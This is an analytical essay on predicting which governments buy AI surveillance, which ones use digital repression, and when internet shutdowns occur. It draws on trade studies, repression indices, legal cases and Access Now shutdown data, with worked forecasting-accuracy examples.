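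In the data behind these models, the average autocracy or weak democracy made 2.2 of its 8.5 deals (26%) with Chinese companies, compared with 1.6 of 18.2 (9%) for the average mature democracy. American companies accounted for another 0.8 of the 8.5, so nearly two-thirds of the deals in autocracies and weak democracies went to sellers from other countries. Germany, for example, was second only to China in smart-city deals worldwide, with 124 to China's 158.

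Some governments deliberately buy from companies in several countries. Saudi Arabia has hired Huawei to build safe cities, while the British arms maker BAE has sold it mass surveillance systems and Japan's NEC has sold it face-recognition cameras. Thai officials told Feldstein that they avoid depending on any one foreign power.

Chinese aid does not seem to explain why autocracies lean towards China. Beraja and colleagues tested this explanation because a government that already uses Chinese infrastructure might find Chinese cameras easier to install. A standard deviation more Chinese aid was associated with a change of only 0.004 in the likelihood of buying surveillance AI (standard error 0.049), and controlling for aid barely changed the regime coefficient, which was 0.218 with the control. When they split aid into types, only financing had a positive association, and it was weak (0.036,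 standard error 0.021). This leaves some room for Feldstein's examples of cheap credit, but the results do not support aid as a general explanation.

Another possible explanation for the difference between the two exporters is American restraint. Of the 23 American companies in the data, IBM, Microsoft and Google have announced limits on sales of this kind, the earliest in 2018. Beraja and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on deals up to 2017. In those deals, American exports leaned towards mature democracies by about 23 points, so the later limits cannot have created the difference. China's tilt shrank to 0.166 (standard error 0.099), but that figure may be a mistake. Every Chinese estimate in this analysis is identical, to the third decimal, to the one in a separate check that uses only the deals from Carnegie's sources, and two different samples should not give the same numbers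 throughout.

Among autocracies and weak democracies, those with less domestic investment in AI bought more of their surveillance from China. Beraja and colleagues also replaced regime type in their model with each of 167 other national characteristics in turn. Regime type had one of the strongest associations, though a few others, such as a large labour force and high energy production, also had strong ones.

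The researchers could not test two explanations they find plausible. Chinese products may be better at political control, because companies developed them for Chinese police forces that wanted to suppress unrest. Or the Chinese government may quietly subsidise sales to governments it wants as friends.

### When they buy

If autocracies buy Chinese surveillance to control their people, they should buy more of it when people protest. Beraja and colleagues measured unrest with GDELT, a database of events that software extracts from news around the world. They counted 18.4 million events as unrest, using a broad definition that covers protests and violence but also demands, investigations and expressions of disapproval.

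The study compares years of high and low unrest within each autocracy or weak democracy, which controls for everything about a country that stays constant. It also controls for changes common to all countries in a given year. With one standard deviation more unrest, a country was 7.3 percentage points more likely to make at least one surveillance AI deal with China that year (standard error 4.1). That estimate is 1.8 times its standard error, a little short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Allowing each country its own upward or downward trend raises the estimate to 9.4 points (standard error 4.7), and controls for trade and GDP barely change it. For smart-city deals, in which the government is the explicit buyer, the estimates range from 4.0 to 5.6 points.

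Unrest and purchases of AI surveillance could share a cause, such as a ruler who has been tightening control for years. In that case imports would tend to rise before the unrest. Beraja and colleagues found no such rise. Imports two years before a period of unrest did not differ significantly from imports one year before it (-0.025, standard error 0.021). They take this as a sign that unrest causes the purchases. But the test compares only two years, and because their data are annual, a government that bought cameras in March and faced protests in October would count as having bought them in response.

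News coverage might also explain part of the pattern, because a country that attracts more reporters in a given year will have more recorded unrest and perhaps more recorded deals. But in mature democracies, where the same bias should operate, unrest was not associated with more Chinese deals (-0.055, standard error 0.049). Imports of Chinese weapons, recorded in a separate arms-trade database, followed a pattern similar to that of surveillance AI, while Chinese construction investment did not. Both results support the idea that these governments were responding to a threat.

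The claim that they turn specifically to China when this happens is weaker. Beraja and colleagues report no comparable response in purchases from the United States, but their estimate for those purchases is also positive, at 0.110 with a standard error of 0.152. It is too imprecise to rule out either no response or one much stronger than the response in purchases from China.

Beraja and colleagues also asked whether purchases during unrest accompany a decline in political institutions. For 46 autocracies and weak democracies, they measured how an index of election quality changed between 2005–2007 and roughly 2018–2020. Countries that bought more Chinese surveillance AI in years of high unrest saw larger declines. The coefficient was -0.556 (standard error 0.209) per standard deviation of such purchases, which is large for an index on which countries typically differ by about 0.7. They suggest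 that both the purchases and the decline came from rulers seeking more control, and do not claim that the cameras caused the decline.

The evidence for even this modest reading is weak in places. For smart-city purchases, the coefficient is -0.206 with a standard error of 0.240, which could easily be chance. The part of the index that covers fair elections, such as whether opposition leaders could run, showed no decline in the simplest version of the model (0.091, standard error 0.340). A country's overall index score also falls if there are riots and protests after an election, so unrest affects both which purchases count and the outcome. Controlling for total unrest, as some versions of the model do, only partly solves this problem.

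### The dispute over China's role

Hamid Akin Unver and Arhan Ertan reached a different conclusion about China in *Politics of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2022), which examines what determines whether a country imports AI products from China or from the United States. They used datasets from Stanford University, the Carnegie Endowment and the World Bank, and a multinomial logit, a model that estimates how each predictor shifts the odds among several outcomes, such as buying from one country rather than the other. They found that regime type helps to explain American exports but not Chinese ones. The United States sells to a smaller group of wealthy countries, and income per person and military spending are among the strongest predictors of its exports. China sells to more countries, of every regime type and income level, and they found no robust pattern among its customers.

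Unver and Ertan and the trade study by Beraja and colleagues both find that China's surveillance deals split almost evenly between mature democracies and other countries, while American deals concentrate in mature democracies. After adjusting for other differences between countries, Beraja and colleagues find that regime type matters for Chinese sales but not for American ones, and Unver and Ertan find the reverse.

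The findings differ partly because Unver and Ertan studied high-technology AI products in general, while Beraja and colleagues studied surveillance. Beraja and colleagues found that regime type makes no difference to China's exports of other frontier technologies, so a broader category could easily dilute an effect of regime type that exists only for surveillance.

Income is probably the more important difference. Beraja and colleagues control for a country's total GDP, but their main models do not include income per person alongside regime type. Autocracies and weak democracies tend to be poorer, and poorer governments may choose Chinese equipment because it is cheap. Comparing surveillance with other technologies removes some of this effect, but recording only whether trade occurred is a crude way to measure a preference for low prices. The result does hold when Beraja and colleagues use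 the amount of trade instead (0.805 standard deviations, standard error 0.343). If their 22-point gap remained after controlling for income per person, the case for a political explanation would be much stronger, but if it vanished, Unver and Ertan would be right that China mainly serves the cheaper end of the market.

Feldstein's 2019 index lists Chinese surveillance technology in 63 countries and American technology in 32, and Beraja and colleagues found 83 countries buying from China and 57 from the United States. Unver and Ertan, however, report that more countries import surveillance and policing AI from the United States than from China, which they say overturns a common view. Definitions may account for the discrepancy, since some researchers may count software for analysing police data as surveillance and others as ordinary business software. On this evidence, a forecaster should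 assume that China has more surveillance customers.

In *Democratization, state capacity and developmental correlates of international artificial intelligence trade*, Unver and Ertan (2023) followed AI importers from 2010 to 2020. They found that Chinese AI and high-tech exports were not associated with democratic backsliding, the gradual weakening of democratic institutions. Where importers of Chinese AI did become more autocratic, importers of American AI did too. On most measures, buying from either country had no significant effect on state capacity, a government's ability to carry out its decisions.

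This contradicts Beraja and colleagues less than it seems to. They too found that election quality declined in autocracies and weak democracies that bought American surveillance AI during unrest (-0.671, standard error 0.360). The decline was about as large as for Chinese purchases, but the estimate is less certain. Their result covers only purchases in years of high unrest, whereas Unver and Ertan looked at imports in general. Both can be right if governments buy mostly for traffic and crime control in quiet years and for crackdowns in a crisis. Neither team has evidence that Chinese equipment does more political damage than American equipment used by the same government.

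Together, the studies suggest that knowing a government is autocratic should barely change a forecaster's estimate of how likely it is to buy AI surveillance, after accounting for the size of its economy. But it should raise the estimated probability that the government will buy some from China. How much of that increase comes from politics and how much from price is still unclear, but a forecaster doesn't need to know this to predict the supplier.

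### Why a significant predictor may not predict much

A statistically significant coefficient can still be of little use to a forecaster. Significance means that an association is unlikely to be pure chance, but a forecaster needs to know how well the variable separates buyers from non-buyers.

In a simplified version of the Chinese supply result, with invented numbers, China sells surveillance AI to 20 of 50 mature democracies and to 31 of 50 other countries. The gap is 22 percentage points, with a standard error of about 10 points, so it is statistically significant. Both figures are similar to those Beraja and colleagues estimated. A forecaster who guesses that the other countries buy and the mature democracies do not is right about 61 of the 100 countries, compared with 51 for someone who guesses that every country buys. The first forecast has an AUC of 0.61. Forecasting 40% for each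 mature democracy and 62% for each other country gives a Brier score of 0.238, about 5% better than the 0.250 from giving every country the base rate of 51%.

If there were 10,000 countries with the same percentages, the standard error would shrink to about one point and the gap would be 22 times its standard error, which is highly significant. The AUC would still be 0.61, and the Brier score would still improve by 5%. More data make a researcher surer that a difference exists without making the difference any larger. This explains how Beraja and colleagues, with 402,300 rows, could get an estimate of +0.033 that is nearly five times its standard error, even though a country's regime type gives almost no information about whether it imports surveillance AI.

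The same test applies to the unrest result. Autocracies and weak democracies averaged 2.2 Chinese deals over 14 years, so at most about 16% of country-years had one. A standard deviation more unrest would raise that to about 23%. But most years are close to average, so adjusting every country's probability in line with its unrest would lower the Brier score by only about 0.073 squared, or 0.005, from 0.132 to 0.127. This assumes that unrest varies as much from year to year within a country as it does across the whole sample, so the real improvement is probably smaller. A protest wave in an autocracy is a reason to watch for a Chinese contract, though in most such years there won't be one.

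For comparison, knowing which countries were among the top 50 military spenders would lower the Brier score on Feldstein's 2019 index by 23%, from 0.245 to 0.189. Knowing a country's regime type helps still less if the forecaster already knows its wealth and military budget, because these predictors are correlated.

All of these scores overstate how well the predictors work, because they come from the same data in which researchers first noticed the associations. Researchers could run an out-of-sample test by building a model on deals up to 2017 and using it to predict later ones, since more than half of the deals that Beraja and colleagues collected date from 2018 or later.

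## Which governments turn the tools against their own people?

Regime type barely helps predict which governments will buy AI surveillance, but it is one of the strongest predictors of which ones will use digital tools against their critics. How a government already treats those critics offline may be an even better predictor. It is harder to establish whether considering courts and privacy laws would improve the prediction further, and recent cases from democracies provide conflicting evidence.

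### Feldstein's index of use

Feldstein's work on purchases left open what governments did with the technology. *The Rise of Digital Repression* (Feldstein, 2021) addressed that question with field research in Thailand, the Philippines and Ethiopia and an index of digital repression around the world. The latest version of the index, Feldstein's *Digital Repression Index (updated 2024 data)* (2026), covers 2004 to 2024. It draws on the Digital Society survey of country experts and uses factor analysis to estimate a single scale underlying answers that tend to rise and fall together.

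The repression score draws on eight survey questions about what governments and political parties do. They cover filtering websites, shutting down the internet, blocking social media, censoring it, monitoring it, arresting people for political posts, and the spread of false information at home by the government and by political parties. A separate capacity score draws on four questions about what a government could do, such as whether it is able to filter the internet. The survey doesn't cover cameras, so forecasting their use from the index requires assuming that rulers who arrest bloggers will also use cameras to identify people in crowds, a plausible assumption that the index can't be used to test.

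*Measuring Digital Repression* (Feldstein, 2023) gives its highest scores for 2022 to North Korea, Turkmenistan, Eritrea, South Sudan, Iran and China, and its lowest to Sweden, Denmark, Norway, Portugal, Lithuania and Finland. The regional averages show that governments' use of digital repression can differ widely from their ownership of surveillance tools. Sub-Saharan Africa had few adopters of AI surveillance in 2019, yet Africa averages 0.29 for digital repression, compared with -0.74 for Europe and Eurasia.

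More authoritarian governments score higher on the index. Part of this pattern comes from measurement, because the same network of experts rates both democracy and digital repression, and an expert who has just watched a crackdown may rate the country worse on both. Feldstein told the United States Institute of Peace that curtailing political liberties, for example by banning parties or censoring speech, is "causally related" to digital repression. He may be right, but online censorship is a form of censorship, so a model that predicts it from censorship in general is partly circular.

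Freedom House's ratings are a partly independent check on Feldstein's ordering. The 2025 edition of *Freedom on the Net* rated 72 countries on 21 indicators. China and Myanmar did worst, which fits that ordering, although the report does not cover North Korea or Turkmenistan. But half of the 18 countries rated "Free" also lost points that year, according to Help Net Security's *The internet isn’t free*, and the next edition of *Freedom on the Net*, covering June 2025 to May 2026, recorded a 16th consecutive yearly decline in internet freedom worldwide. Regime type is a good predictor of which countries rank at the top and bottom of these lists, but much less useful for predicting which democracy will decline next.

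### Capacity without repression, and the reverse

Capacity alone does not appear to explain how much governments control the internet. *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) compares governments' capacity for digital repression with their use of it, using the same survey for 2000 to 2017. Dictatorships had slightly more capacity than democracies but used far more digital repression. Dictatorships scored higher on repression than on capacity and democracies scored lower, but the two indices have separate scales, so these gaps don't measure how much of its capacity a government uses.

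Eritrea and Tajikistan combine high repression with low capacity, probably because crude methods such as shutdowns need little skill. Singapore is closer to the opposite. It ranks in the lowest third for digital repression among the autocracies that Frantz and colleagues studied, although its government planned in 2018 to put face-recognition cameras in lampposts. That low score does not show that Singapore's rulers tolerate opposition, because they have other means of suppressing it, including defamation suits that bankrupt opponents. Belarus ranks even lower for the years to 2017, but its authorities cut the internet during the protests that followed the 2020 election, so a low score can also mean that a government has not yet felt threatened.

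Unlike Frantz and colleagues, Lucaccini (2025) finds in *Digital Authoritarianism* that democracies have more capacity than autocracies but generally don't use it against their own people, except under illiberal leaders, when they behave much like autocracies. In both studies, capacity alone is a poor guide. Forecasters should be careful with the exception, since people often call leaders illiberal because of how they have treated critics.

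Frantz and Kendall-Taylor, in a chapter of *Digital Repression*, edited by Ogden and Hagen (2023), report that democracies use less digital repression as they grow richer, while richer dictatorships have greater capacity for it but use it no more or less than poorer ones. They suggest that rich democracies tend to have stronger institutions. If so, income is partly a proxy for the strength of courts and parliaments.

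Capacity does affect what repression achieves. Feldstein argues that digital tools can transform political control in countries such as China and Russia, which have capable security services, but do much less in Bangladesh or Uganda, where too few people are trained to interpret the data and act on it. The missing memory cards in Kampala's camera network fit this view.

### Does digital repression replace violence?

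Beraja suggests that AI could make autocracies look less violent, because a ruler who can identify organisers early might need fewer beatings and killings. Alternatively, better information might make violence less risky for the ruler, because officers can target the people they are after and provoke less anger among everyone else.

Frantz and colleagues tested the two ideas on dictatorships. For each country, they checked whether a rise in digital repression from one year to the next went with a rise in torture and political killings, as measured by a V-Dem index of physical violence. The two moved together, whereas they should have moved in opposite directions if digital repression replaced violence. North Korea's permanently high scores on both do not drive this result, because the test used changes rather than levels. The result held when the researchers controlled for digital capacity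 and citizens' online activity, and when they excluded civil wars and the years in which regimes collapsed.

Frantz and colleagues conclude that digital repression leads to more violence, because past digital repression helped to predict later violence beyond what past violence predicted, and the reverse did not hold. But if a frightened government decided on a shutdown and a campaign of arrests in the same week, the shutdown would come first because arrests take more planning, and the same sequence would appear without either causing the other. Their Egyptian example does show a direct link. According to reports they cite, hackers working for the government read dissidents' files and tracked their locations, and the authorities then arrested at least 33 opposition figures.

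The political scientist Anita Gohdes studied Syria, where the government controlled internet access during the civil war. Her early work compared daily records of government killings with nationwide internet outages from March 2011 to September 2013. State violence spiked just before and during the outages, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital rights group.

Gohdes then compared provinces, using software to classify more than 60,000 records of killings by the regime as targeted, meaning the victims were chosen individually, or untargeted. About one killing in four was targeted where the internet was fully accessible, compared with fewer than one in ten where there was no internet (Gohdes 2014). She argues in *Repression Technology* (2020) that an open network lets the state read its opponents' messages and find particular people, especially in areas it does not fully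 control. Cutting the network makes it harder for opponents to organise but leaves the state without precise targets.

These are shares, so they do not show that surveillance led to more targeted killings in total. In an invented example, the regime kills 100 people in a connected province, 25 of them targeted, and 300 in a disconnected one, 27 of them targeted. The shares are 25% and 9%, close to what Gohdes found, but the number of targeted killings is almost the same. The regime may also have cut the internet in the places it was about to bomb. Still, her finding is a reason not to read a restored connection as a sign of restraint, since the government may have switched from censorship to surveillance.

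The Syrian records and the cross-national data both predate most of the camera networks in use today. They do not support the hope that software will make repression gentler, but they cannot rule out that a very capable state could one day deter people so well that it rarely needs force.

### Courts, parliaments, the press and privacy law

Feldstein wrote in 2022 that abuse of AI surveillance tends to follow restrictions on political liberties, and is less likely in countries whose laws protect privacy and let citizens seek redress. Trade data collected by Beraja and colleagues offer some support. According to Olvera, institutions in mature democracies did not erode after those countries imported surveillance AI, even from China, but institutions in weak democracies did.

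Institutions like these usually last. Of the 87 countries rated "Free" in 2005, 76 stayed Free throughout the next two decades, according to Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026). The other 11 lost that rating at some point, an average of about 0.7% of the group a year. That base rate is reassuring for a government with strong courts, but it counts only changes big enough to affect a country's rating, and police can misuse a database without one.

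Counts of abuse make it hard to test which institution prevents it, because a free press both discourages abuse and exposes it. In Greece, for example, according to Ogden and Hagen, the intelligence service monitored the financial journalist Thanasis Koukakis in 2020, and he learned of it only in 2022, from the Citizen Lab. The service had also tapped the phone of Nikos Androulakis, the leader of an opposition party. A prosecutor had authorised the surveillance, so legal approval did not protect either man. Journalists exposed the case, and the head of the service and the prime minister's secretary-general resigned, though the government denied having used spyware. In a country without such reporters, the same surveillance would have been missing from the count of abuses.

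Limits can also change how governments repress people rather than how much. Brazil has a strong tradition of free expression, and Feldstein argues in Ogden and Hagen's book that blocking websites there would provoke a backlash, so politicians turned to disinformation. Brazil would therefore look like a success in an index that counted only censorship.

The law protects some people better than others. Feldstein describes how Indian police use face recognition in sweeps that often target poor neighbourhoods with many Muslims and migrants. The Israeli military uses it to monitor Palestinians. These governments answer to voters, but the people they watch are minorities or cannot vote them out. This pattern suggests that a forecaster assessing a democracy should ask whom the government could watch without losing an election, as well as whether it is likely to watch everyone.

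### Four legal settings in 2025 and 2026

The European Union has the most detailed legal limit. Article 5 of its AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025, forbids police to use real-time remote face recognition in public places. It makes exceptions for finding missing people and victims of abduction or trafficking, for preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and for locating suspects in listed serious crimes. Even then, a country must first pass a law permitting the use, and a court or independent authority normally has to approve it in advance. But police may search recorded footage under looser rules, and the Act exempts systems used only for national security. Each member state also decides how far its public authorities can be fined.

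Hungary tested these limits almost at once. In March 2025 its parliament, where Prime Minister Viktor Orbán's party had a two-thirds majority, banned Pride marches as a breach of a 2021 "child protection" law and let police use face recognition to identify people who attended. Attending a banned march is not on the AI Act's list of serious crimes, but police who filmed the march and searched for faces later could argue that the Act's ban on real-time face recognition did not cover them. The civil-society alliance CIVICUS called the law "unthinkable in a functioning democracy". In June 2025 a huge crowd marched in Budapest anyway, and police then said they would not penalise participants.

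Orbán lost the election of April 2026, and Péter Magyar took office in May. The police accepted the next Pride march, announced for 27 June, but the provisions that officers could use against marchers were still in force, according to HVG's *Civil szervezetek kérik a kormánytól és a parlamenttől a Pride megtartását ellehetetlenítő* (2026). In September, Human Rights Watch welcomed the government's first steps but considered the reforms incomplete, in *Reforms to Hungary's Anti-LGBT Laws Welcome, but More to Do* (2026). In October, parliament voted to cut the anti-LGBTQ provisions from the 2021 law, according to Euronews' *Hungary MPs vote to cut anti-LGBTQ+ legislation from Orbán-era law* (2026). That removes the ground for banning Pride, but does not by itself remove the power to use face recognition against people who attend other banned assemblies.

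British police use live face recognition far more than Hungarian police ever did. British forces scanned about 4.7 million faces in 2024, and the government did not open a consultation on a dedicated legal framework until December 2025. Police say they are looking for wanted people, and no programme aimed at the opposition has so far come to light through Britain's courts, press or elections. A forecaster relying only on the text of the law would have expected more political use in Britain, which had no specific statute, than in Hungary, where the AI Act applied.

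Since 2025, immigration officers in the United States have used Mobile Fortify, a phone app that compares a person's face with federal databases. This clearly counts as monitoring and sorting inhabitants, but whether its purpose is political control is disputed. The administration describes it as ordinary law enforcement, while critics fear that officers will also use it on protesters. The Privacy Act of 1974 covers citizens and permanent residents but not most other immigrants, so the people most exposed to the app have the weakest legal claim against it. The country's score in *Freedom in the World* fell three points for 2025, to 81 out of 100, its lowest since Freedom House began publishing such scores in 2002. The reasons included threats and reprisals for nonviolent speech, according to humanrightsdefenders.blog's *Freedom House report* (2026).

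### Do laws cause restraint?

Countries that pass strict privacy laws may be the ones whose governments already had little wish to spy on critics. If so, the laws would still help a forecaster identify such governments, but passing the same law in a country with different politics would change very little. The British, Hungarian and Greek cases fit this view. In Greece, the legal safeguard was a signature, which officials obtained.

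But some laws followed abuse. Feldstein recounts that American agencies used electronic surveillance to monitor and harass civil rights activists and protesters, and that Congress responded with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978. One could reply that public opinion had already turned against the agencies by then and restrained them as much as the law did.

Court rulings are a cleaner test, because a judge can stop a programme that the government still wants. The Dutch government ran a system called SyRI, which combined official records to flag people as likely welfare cheats. In February 2020, a court in The Hague ruled that SyRI violated the right to private life. The same government then stopped using it and did not appeal.

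In Britain, the Court of Appeal found in August 2020 that police in South Wales had used live face recognition unlawfully, because their rules gave officers too much freedom over whom to look for and where to put the cameras. The police rewrote the rules and resumed scanning, and use of the technology across the country has since grown greatly.

Elections can reverse a programme too, though in Hungary the reversal has been slow and partial. Five months after Magyar took office, parliament had removed the rule behind the Pride ban, which AFP called the first significant step of its kind under the new government, according to Meduza's *Hungary’s parliament removes Viktor Orbán-era LGBTQ ‘propaganda’ restrictions* (2026). Orbán's party had introduced the bill for the ban on a Monday and passed it the next day. A forecaster therefore learns less from whether a legal limit exists than from who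 could repeal it. A limit that the governing party can remove in two days predicts little beyond that party's current intentions, but one that can't be removed without the agreement of a court or the opposition may hold even after those intentions change.

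## Can internet shutdowns be predicted?

Forecasters can predict fairly well which countries will have an internet shutdown in the coming year, mostly by checking which countries have had one before. They have had much less success predicting the day. Shutdowns around scheduled events, such as elections and school exams, are a partial exception.

### What leads a government to cut the internet

National shutdowns happen almost entirely in autocracies and weak democracies. *Destination Unreachable* (Bischof, Pitcher and colleagues, 2023) combined Access Now's list of shutdowns with IODA's record of outages from January 2018 to August 2021, keeping only events that affected a whole country. It counted 219 shutdowns in 35 countries. It also counted 714 outages that no government had ordered, such as those caused by cable cuts or power failures, in 150 countries. On V-Dem's scale of liberal democracy,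 which runs from 0 to 1, the median score was 0.15 for country-years with a shutdown and 0.47 for those with neither a shutdown nor an outage. No country-year with a shutdown scored above 0.49.

However, country-years with a spontaneous outage had a median of only 0.28. Autocracies tend to be poorer and to invest less in their networks, so their internet also fails more often by accident. Regime type therefore helps predict that a country's internet will go down, but it is less useful for determining whether somebody turned it off.

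Network ownership helps distinguish governments that shut down the internet from those that don't. Freyburg and Garbe (2018) argue in *Blocking the Bottleneck* that a government's ability to cut the internet depends on its relationship with the companies that provide it. In sub-Saharan Africa, the region they studied, state-owned providers and shutdowns tended to go together. They report that shutdowns accompanied almost a third of the region's national elections between 2014 and 2016. Garbe (2023) puts the share at one-third for 2015 to 2020, counting blocks on particular websites as well as full cuts.

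Bischof and colleagues found a similar pattern worldwide. They measured the share of each country's internet addresses that belonged to majority state-owned companies. Among countries with state-owned providers, shutdowns were more common where this share was high, but spontaneous outages were not. State ownership may make a shutdown easier to carry out, since a state company has little reason to refuse an order. Alternatively, rulers who want control may keep the telephone company in state hands and would order shutdowns anyway. Among the country-years with a shutdown, the average democracy score was 0.13 where the state controlled most of the addresses and 0.22 where it did not, so the more autocratic governments in this group also tended to own the networks.

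A government doesn't need to own internet providers to shut them down. In Uganda in January 2026, the communications regulator ordered all providers to cut service, according to Access Now's *2026 elections and internet shutdowns watch*. Satellite internet may make ownership even less useful as a predictor, because the provider is usually a foreign company. Governments have responded by targeting the equipment and its users. Rosson and Anthonio count 14 shutdowns of satellite internet in 2025, up from four in 2024. Syria's communications ministry confiscated Starlink terminals that more than 5,000 people relied on, and Iran made it a crime to buy or use one without authorisation.

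Rulers who can cut the internet leave it on most of the time, so a forecaster also needs to know what prompts them to act. Of the 313 shutdowns that Rosson and Anthonio list for 2025, 125 accompanied armed conflict, 64 accompanied protests or political instability, 12 accompanied elections and 11 accompanied exams. Six of the election shutdowns also count as protest shutdowns, so at least 107 shutdowns had some other trigger, such as communal violence or a religious holiday.

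Conflict accounts for the most shutdowns largely because of Myanmar, where the military and eight other groups or governments imposed 95. But shutdowns related to protests occurred in 19 countries, compared with 14 for conflict. Protests are therefore more useful for forecasting which countries will have a shutdown than the total number of shutdowns suggests.

### Election days, protest days and coups

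Bischof and colleagues also measured how often a shutdown happened on the same day as a political event. For each country and day, they recorded whether there was an election, coup or protest, and whether there was a national shutdown or spontaneous outage.

| Event | Chance of a shutdown that day | Chance of a shutdown on other days | Chance of an outage that day | Chance of an outage on other days |
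|---|---|---|---|---|
| Election | 1.6% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Coup | 28.6% | 0.1% | 0% | 0.2% |
| Protest | 0.9% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.2% |

A shutdown was 16 times as likely on an election day as on other days, and nine times as likely on a protest day. Spontaneous outages showed no such association, which supports the view that governments chose when to cut the internet. The results also held in comparisons of days within the same country, and when weeks were used instead of days. The estimate for coups is much less certain because the data contain only seven, two of which coincided with shutdowns (28.6%). With one fewer shutdown, the figure would have been 14%. The protest data cover only autocracies in 2018 and 2019.

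National shutdowns were 16 times as common on election days as on other days, but more than 98% of election days passed without one. Elections are also rare. If a country votes once every two years and the rates in the table apply to it, it can expect 0.016 shutdowns on election day and about 0.73 on the other 729 days, so only about 2% of its shutdowns would fall on election day. Elections account for 4% of shutdowns in Access Now's broader count for 2025, which includes regional cuts and platform blocks in the weeks around a vote.

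Forecasters also need to know about an event in advance. Election dates are public, but coup plotters keep their plans secret, and protests are often announced only a few days ahead. Sometimes the restriction comes first. In Nepal in September 2025, the government blocked 26 social media platforms, and the block set off mass protests.

Shutdowns during exams are probably the easiest to forecast, because exam dates are known well in advance. Algeria and Jordan block messaging apps during exams every year, and Kenya blocked Telegram during its secondary school exams in 2025 for the third year in a row. Syria kept cutting the internet for exams after the fall of the Assad government, which had started the practice. However, these shutdowns are little help in predicting whether a government will silence its opponents.

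### A forecast from one fact

A simple forecast needs only Access Now's list of countries that have had a shutdown since 2016. Of the 93 countries on the list before 2025, 45 (48%) had a shutdown that year, compared with seven (7%) of the roughly 100 countries with no shutdown on record. The pattern was similar in 2024, when 54 countries had shutdowns, seven of them for the first time, according to TechRadar's *2024 was the worst year on record for internet freedoms* (2025).

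| Earlier shutdown on record? | Had one in 2024 | Had one in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 47 of 86 (55%) | 45 of 93 (48%) |
| No | 7 of about 107 (7%) | 7 of about 100 (7%) |

The 2024 rates allow a small out-of-sample test. A forecast made at the end of 2024 that gave each country with a record of shutdowns a 55% chance of a shutdown in 2025, and every other country 7%, would have had a Brier score of 0.156. Giving every country the overall 2024 rate of 28% would have scored 0.197, so the first forecast is about 21% better. Its AUC is 0.76. It uses no data on regime type, wealth or protests, so a more complicated model should beat it to justify the added complexity.

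Access Now counts a shutdown again in each year that it continues, which makes prediction easier. According to its *When repression meets resistance*, 54 shutdowns in 26 countries were already under way when 2025 began, so those countries were certain to be counted for 2025. Another 67 countries had past shutdowns but none continuing, and 19 of them (28%) had one in 2025. Ranking countries by whether they had a continuing shutdown, only past ones or none raises the AUC to 0.85, but much of the improvement comes from identifying platform blocks that had not ended.

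The same method gives a forecast for 2026 that anyone can check against Access Now's next report. Shutdowns in 33 countries continued into the year. If shutdowns also occur in 28% of the other 67 countries with a record of them, and in 7% of countries without one, the total will be about 58 countries.

The 7% for first-time offenders also needs a closer look, because the seven countries did very different things.

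| Country | What happened in 2025 | Occasion |
|---|---|---|
| Angola | The government cut the internet for at least three hours on 19 July | Planned protests over fuel prices |
| Panama | The government cut internet and mobile phone service in one province for nearly two weeks in June and July | Protests over pension reform |
| Papua New Guinea | The police minister shut down Facebook for two days in March | The government cited misinformation and pornography |
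| Albania | The government banned TikTok for a year in March | A teenager had killed another |
| Cambodia | The government cut off internet service arriving from Thailand on 13 June | Border tensions with Thailand |
| Lithuania | The government blocked two Russian social networks in May | European Union sanctions on Russia |
| United States | TikTok went offline for 14 hours in January | A national security law |

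Only Angola, Panama and Papua New Guinea cut off their own public at a politically tense moment. Papua New Guinea is the least clear case. The prime minister was due in court in a corruption case around the time of the block, and critics suspected the government was suppressing dissent or testing its powers for later use. If all three count, the rate of first-time political shutdowns was about 3%, not 7%.

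The 48% is also too high as a measure of political shutdowns. The 45 countries include the Central African Republic, whose internet failed because of a shutdown in Cameroon, and Algeria, whose only entry is for exams. Latvia's single entry is probably its block, in place since 2022, on the same Russian networks. Eritrea and North Korea, meanwhile, have no entry for 2025, although both are near the top of Feldstein's index of digital repression. Perhaps so few people there are online that the governments have little to shut down, or that nobody could report a shutdown.

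Countries that have shut down the internet do not always do so again. Of the countries that had a shutdown between 2016 and 2024, 23 had them in only one calendar year. Senegal had five politically motivated shutdowns in three years, according to *Internet shutdowns are increasing dramatically in Africa* (2026), an article on Polity, a South African news site unrelated to the Polity index. But Senegal is not on Access Now's list for 2025, the year a West African regional court ruled one of its earlier shutdowns unlawful. Shutdowns can also resume after a pause, as in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where a pause began in 2019 but the government cut the internet in the city of Goma in January 2025 as rebels advanced.

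### Do the models beat it?

In 2017, the investigative group Bellingcat published *Forecasting An Internet Shutdown*, an early attempt to predict one. It proposed assessing a government's motive, capability and deterrents, and tried this on Paraguay, where protesters had just set fire to the Congress over a plan to let the president run again. To assess motive, Bellingcat tracked protest hashtags, one of which had appeared in 26,000 tweets in a week, and found that interest faded after legislators suspended the plan. The government had a monopoly on landlines, but most people used mobile internet from several competing companies, which might have resisted a shutdown order. The main deterrent was the economic cost. Bellingcat concluded that a shutdown was unlikely.

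Bellingcat's checklist is sensible, but a single forecast without a probability isn't enough to show whether it works. Paraguay had never had an internet shutdown, so anyone forecasting from past shutdowns alone would also have thought one unlikely. A proper test would apply the checklist in advance to dozens of countries, including some that have had shutdowns but where Bellingcat expects none.

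The Internet Society's NetLoss calculator does give numbers. Its purpose is to estimate what shutdowns cost an economy, and it estimates the risk of a shutdown along the way. Tagat, Phokeer and Kreitem (2024), in *Net Loss*, describe the method. They fitted a model to data from 92 countries that has roughly this form:

chance of a shutdown = *a* + *b* × (earlier shutdown) + *c* × (government's capacity to shut down the internet) + *d* × (conflict events) + *e* × (election) + features of the country's internet market

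The capacity measure comes from the Digital Society survey. The conflict data come from a project that records battles, protests, riots, violence against civilians and other developments around the world.

In NetLoss, an earlier shutdown was the strongest predictor and raised the chance of another by 21.1 percentage points. The simple forecast also relies on earlier shutdowns. The association with earlier shutdowns came mainly from countries whose internet traffic depends heavily on a few networks. One more reported riot raised the chance of a shutdown by about 3.4%, and other kinds of conflict event had no statistically significant effect.

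The Internet Society published some of the resulting scores in 2024 in *Internet Resilience Provides Clues for Verifying Internet Shutdown Risk*, so they can be compared with what happened in 2025. Seventeen of the scored countries already had a shutdown on record.

| NetLoss risk | Countries | Had a shutdown in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Above 5% | Myanmar (100%), India, Afghanistan, Ethiopia, Syria, Iraq, Chad, Sudan | 8 of 8 |
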